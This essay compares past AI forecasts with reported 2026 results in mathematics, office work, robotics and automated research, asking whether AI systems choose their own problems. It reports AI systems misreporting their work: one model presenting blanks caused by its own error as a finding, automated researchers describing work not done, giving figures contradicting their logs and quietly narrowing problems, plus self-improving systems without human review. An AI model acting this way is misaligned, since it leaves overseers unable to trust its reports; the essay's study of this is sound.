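Moravec and Kurzweil predicted computing power more accurately than what computers would be able to do with it. By Carlsmith's estimate, supercomputers matched the brain's computing power by 2010, as Moravec had predicted. But in 1999 Moravec also expected general-purpose robots with the intelligence of a lizard by 2010 and of a mouse by 2020, and the household robots sold in 2010 mostly vacuumed floors. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, has not yet arrived, but volunteers organised by Armstrong judged more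 than half of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2019 to be false.

Confident public forecasts from recent years have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026, and four had missed their dates:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025.
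- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The only forecast that came true was that an AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Five forecasts are too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, especially because the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones.

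Careful forecasters have trouble predicting even one year ahead. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own predictions for the following twelve months. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that, of the ten it graded most recently, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. The newest list ends with "AGI 2027". Lee objects that this prediction gives no definition, so nobody will know how to grade it.

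#### Late on mathematics and code

In mathematics, by contrast, experts have underestimated progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it about 9 percent. An AI from Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

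The 2023 survey also asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Respondents gave even odds of this happening by 2050, 27 years later. An AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, was announced in September 2026, shortly before Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed young mathematicians for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). The 2023 question set a stricter test than producing a solution, because it required the AI to work without further human input, but even allowing for that, 2050 now looks decades too late.

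*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) reports a forecast that came closer. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. An event in 2026 is consistent with that forecast and suggests that 60 percent was too low, although a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong.

AI coding performance nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast while the survey was still open. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. If the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, the slower of the two rates Kokotajlo has used,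 it would reach eight hours less than eight months after the May result.

Forecasters have predicted that AI would solve problems whose answers a computer or an expert can check later than it did, and that it would replace workers or run a household sooner than it has. AI is easier to train when its answers can be checked reliably, and feedback in a hospital or a kitchen is slow and messy. If this pattern continues, the abilities grouped under a single date for "every task" may arrive decades apart.

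### Small animals, monkeys and people

In his 2017 Scientific American essay, Schmidhuber predicted that "within not so many years" an AI would learn to become as smart as a little animal. It would be curious and creative, keep learning, and break problems down into parts it could solve. He expected monkey-level AI to follow and said human-level AI might come soon after that.

AI as a whole did not develop in this order. A squirrel can cross an unfamiliar tree, get into a new bird feeder after a few attempts and remember how. AI systems were winning Olympiad medals while Schmidhuber was still complaining that AI worked badly in the physical world. He gave no test for "as smart as a little animal", so someone who counts only planning and reasoning could say that machines passed that stage unnoticed. But if the phrase includes getting around in the world and learning from a handful of attempts,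 AI acquired some of the hardest human abilities first.

A reasonable defence of his forecast is that he was extrapolating from machines that invent their own goals, while the systems that skipped stages in his sequence had learned from human writing. A language model can learn mathematics from textbooks without first learning what a squirrel knows. Curious machines may still go through the stages he described, and nobody has yet tested the order. But this defence also means that machines reached expert level in some fields by a method he thought would not lead to general intelligence.

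Many AI researchers expected machines to master some skilled physical work before advanced mathematics. In the 2023 survey, they gave even odds that a robot could install the wiring in a new house by 2040, that AI could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2045, and that it could solve a famous open problem by 2050. Moravec had warned against expecting this order in 1988, when he observed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than one-year-olds at seeing and moving. Yet his own later timetable had robots advancing from the level of a lizard to that of a mouse, then a monkey, and reaching human level in 2040.

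## What AI systems in use show about ability and choice of problems

Schmidhuber forecast machines that would both surpass people and choose their own problems, but a system can do one without the other. By December 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, but people had posed the problems years or decades before. The systems were still behind people in office work and robotics, though improving quickly.

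### The Riemann hypothesis

The points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, called its zeros, describe how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude, the company's AI.

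Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. People had to check that the statement matched the problem. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect argument.

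Alpöge had chosen the problem long before any AI could help him with it. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told a television channel that his dream was to solve it. He also chose the starting point, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge replaced the technique with transformations applied one after another, and Claude determined how many the proof required. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

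Outsiders have little evidence beyond this account. Alpöge has not published his prompts or how much computing he used, and he warned that his description of Claude's steps, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Claude may have found the decisive idea, or it may have very skillfully carried out a plan that a specialist had mostly laid out. Either would go beyond what mathematicians had managed in 167 years, but only the first would show that Claude could have set the direction itself.

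The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof very likely correct but said that nobody fully understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's Spanish-language report *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. When Alpöge asked Claude to put the argument into words, it produced more than 250,000 pages that he found unreadable. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the proof is novel to human observers but not yet learnable. That may change, since within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

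### A result that nobody had asked for

Claude had attempted the same problem in the summer with much less guidance. In August 2026 Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

Sumner told Claude to try again. Over a day and a half, it coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each took on part of the work. They wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and reviewed each other's arguments. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks the messages helped, because Claude had at first doubted it could make any progress.

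Claude proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 percent, but it did not prove the hypothesis. The new proof combines earlier work by several mathematicians, including a paper from 2000. Claude then searched 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, had subagents prove it again from scratch, and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

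Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said the work showed that AI can do interesting research and not just solve problems that people have "fed into it" (Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026)). He has a point, since Sumner had not asked for a better percentage. But mathematicians had been raising that percentage for decades, so Claude switched from one of their existing questions to an easier, related one.

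Claude also relied on a person who could not judge the mathematics to tell it to continue. A machine rewarded for compression progress might have switched to another problem after 650 failures. The person's contribution was small, and a simple program could probably send the same messages, but in this case the result depended on them.

### Problems that other people had posed

In July 2026 Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. When Alpöge announced the result, he thanked a friend for "asking about it", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that in early November a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence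 on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in three days.

Business rivalry helped decide what OpenAI's systems worked on. At the end of August, Alpöge posted two cryptic words online, and people at OpenAI took them to mean that Anthropic had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. The next day, OpenAI used a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing to work on a group of mathematics problems. A week later, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge had been working on the same problem for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University.

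Some of the year's best-known achievements are not new mathematics. Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved in the 1990s. Anthropic says the novelty of this proof is in the checking, unlike its work on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Ordinary work

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from work at Epoch, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers listed what they would require of an employee on each task and scored each model by the share of these requirements its work met. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

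Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent. They caution that this does not put AI 65 percent of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. They would have rejected or sent back every submission if a person had made it.

AI models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own error had caused them.

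In November Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although they are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model that scored 82 percent on a list of 50 requirements would leave nine for a person to find and fix. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

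On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. In the mathematical work, by contrast, Claude produced 650 ideas and spent a day and a half checking. This is probably because a computer can test a claim about zeros against known zeros, while a model has no similar test for whether its first research plan is dull. Claude also had a person telling it to continue.

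Epoch's scores may understate progress slightly. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If a test drops every task that AI masters, AI will always look unready for the tasks that remain, but removing this one task does not change the results much.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the share of projects automated by the best model rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026.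 The professional still did better on about five projects in six.

The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick suggests the name "Jagged AGI" for this mixture in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. His definition excludes the physical world and most jobs, because computer work is only part of them.

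### Robots

Schmidhuber regards robots as the missing part, and a test from late November 2026 examined how well language models control one. The company Artificial Analysis gave nine models a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Each model wrote programs to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task, from which they could save instructions for themselves, and were then tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

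*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that all nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without a mistake. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also played a toy piano and completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The models could hardly grasp anything, and whenever a robot got a box onto a shelf, it had squeezed the box between its palms.

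These failures happened in simulation, so worn or fragile hardware cannot explain them. Either the models controlled the hands badly or the simulated hands were too crude for the job. A small experiment with real robot arms also suggests that control is part of the problem. With the original software, GPT-6.2 Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. Researchers then let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, and it succeeded in all 10 attempts, typically in 4 minutes. If the change had made no difference, all five failures would have fallen among the original runs only about 2 percent of the time.

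Control is also improving fast. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 out of 100 on the humanoid test, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 57.5. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the score on RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot, rose from 27.6 to 64.9 percent between the same two versions. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 controls physical robots better even on tasks it never specifically trained for. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's examples, which include unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube.

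Schmidhuber doubts that language models alone can lead to general intelligence. These results are some evidence against that view, because models trained mainly on text and images are learning to move things. They don't address his complaint about durability, which matters because a machine that has to learn from thousands of its own experiments needs hands that survive them. Standing up three bottles in four minutes is also a long way from repairing the wiring in a house.

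### What people specify and what the system decides

A person who gives an AI system a goal may leave many of the decisions to the system. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least 20,000 dollars a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and picked a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. An engineer at Anthropic asked the same model for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents over eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop.

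These systems now routinely set themselves thousands of smaller tasks, but people still choose the overall goal.

| Case | What a person specified | What the system decided |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | The problem and the first approach | Later steps, with the exact division unclear |
| Zeros of the zeta function | An attempt at the Riemann hypothesis | All the mathematics, including the turn to a related problem |
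| Operating system | A prototype, starting from an empty folder | How to build it, test it and divide the work |
| Mollick's business | An income and a limit on his time | Which business to start |

The decisions in the right-hand column all serve somebody's purpose. Mollick's business may be novel, but the model chose it because he wanted money. A machine like the one Schmidhuber describes would choose a problem for what it expected to learn, then use what it learned to choose the next one. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Fable would have chosen municipal water projects unprompted, or that it remembered them afterwards.

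### Automated scientists

Research is the hardest test of choosing problems well, and many groups are trying to automate it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the July 2026 survey that ranked verifiers by reliability, covers 1,250 papers, and 139 of them are about systems that do AI research themselves. Three quarters of those 139 appeared in 2026. The survey sorts systems by who approves an improvement:

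- A person reviews every change.
- An automatic signal, such as a test suite, approves changes, and people audit the outcome and decide what to release.
- The system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without any human review.

Nearly all the papers belong to the middle group. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* finds few systems in the last group, and the fewest among those that do AI research. It considers the most consequential systems to be those that also rewrite their own standard of what counts as better.

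People still mostly decide what to investigate. The survey divides that job into judging whether a line of research is working and choosing which questions deserve an answer. Better verifiers would help with the judging, but not with the choosing. A verifier such as Lean would accept a proof that 4711 plus 3 is 4714 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a system that only counted verified results would count the two equally.

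The survey also describes a failure it calls "scientific amnesia", in which some automated researchers get better results from one project to the next without learning anything about how to do research. A human scientist who has wasted a year on a bad question usually learns something about choosing questions, but a system that keeps only its improved program loses that lesson.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about systems that modify themselves. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, they borrow a three-level scale. At the first level, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better. At the second, it gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. At the third, it gets better at improving itself. They place virtually all current systems at the second level and know of no deployed system that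 has convincingly reached the third.

One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which descends from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and rewrites the code around a language model. It tries each change and measures the result on benchmarks, whereas the original would look for a proof that the change is useful. This makes it practical, but people wrote the benchmarks and so determined the direction in which it can improve.

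#### When a system quietly changes the question

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Ten specialists from US national laboratories had written the problems, so the test measured the systems' ability to do research, not to choose problems. The systems had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 finished papers met all of the specialists' requirements.

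A more serious problem was that 114 of the papers failed a check of scientific integrity. Most often the systems described work they had not done, or gave figures that contradicted their own logs. The other 21 papers came from only three systems:

| System | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 |
| Each of the other six | 0 |

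GPT-6 Astra ranked first but was also the judge, which makes its ranking less convincing. Human scientists always agreed with its judgments of the research's direction, but agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Still, bias is unlikely to explain why six systems failed on every paper. Spending more time did not help either. The system from the Chinese company DeepSeek averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours.

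In 21 cases a system narrowed the problem without saying so. Claude did something similar in August, when it failed at the Riemann hypothesis and proved something weaker, but it reported which statement it had proved, and Lean could confirm it. Plasma physics has no proof checker, and a reader who did not know the original question might mistake the narrower answer for a full one.

The theory gives a reason to expect this. PowerPlay favours whichever new task is easiest to find and solve, and a system under pressure to deliver a paper has a similar incentive. Letting a system choose its own problems is valuable only if it chooses hard ones when they matter and reports its choices to people.

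### AI research inside the companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems use them internally. According to figures cited in the July survey, Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, while people still decided which research problems mattered. Anthropic later estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

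The rise over six months is striking, but Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind it. Hong found that models tend to prefer their own work to better work by people. That doesn't show that they also overrate their share of a project, but they may, which is reason enough to want human ratings too.

An AI can also be said to have "led" a project without having chosen the problem. Claude made every mathematical decision in the August work on zeros, so by most definitions it led that project, but Sumner set the problem and told it when to continue. The share of work that Claude leads could rise to 100 percent while people still chose every question. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from June, says the tools economists use to track automation are too blunt to show how close AI research is to being automated. Three researchers there propose a list of more than 60 tasks that make up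 such research. With such a list, a company could report how often an AI chose the research question separately from how often it wrote the code.

In November METR, an outside organization, drew on internal data to estimate that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, a figure Linford also reports. That estimate and METR's time horizons both measure how well and how fast AI does well-specified tasks that somebody has already defined. A system could improve greatly by either measure without getting better at deciding what to work on.

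Readers outside the company cannot check the estimate in detail. Anthropic published it without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might have helped competitors. The July survey describes the same difficulty across the field, where outsiders learn about self-improvement in the leading laboratories only from what those laboratories publish.

Selective publication distorts estimates of how often a system succeeds more than evidence that it can solve a particular problem. A single proof that passes Lean shows that a system, with whatever help it had, could solve that problem, but not how often the system fails. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. The list of successes would look the same whether its models had attempted 500 problems or 50,000, though the level of ability would be very different. Anthropic reported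 Claude's 650 failed ideas, but only in an announcement of what came after them.

Tests with a fixed set of tasks, like those from Epoch and Carnegie Mellon, avoid this problem because they count failures too. But because people must choose the tasks before the test begins, these tests cannot show whether a system would have found a better question. To test that, a laboratory would have to give a system computing power and no assignment, publish everything the system chose to study, and let specialists judge the choices without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them.
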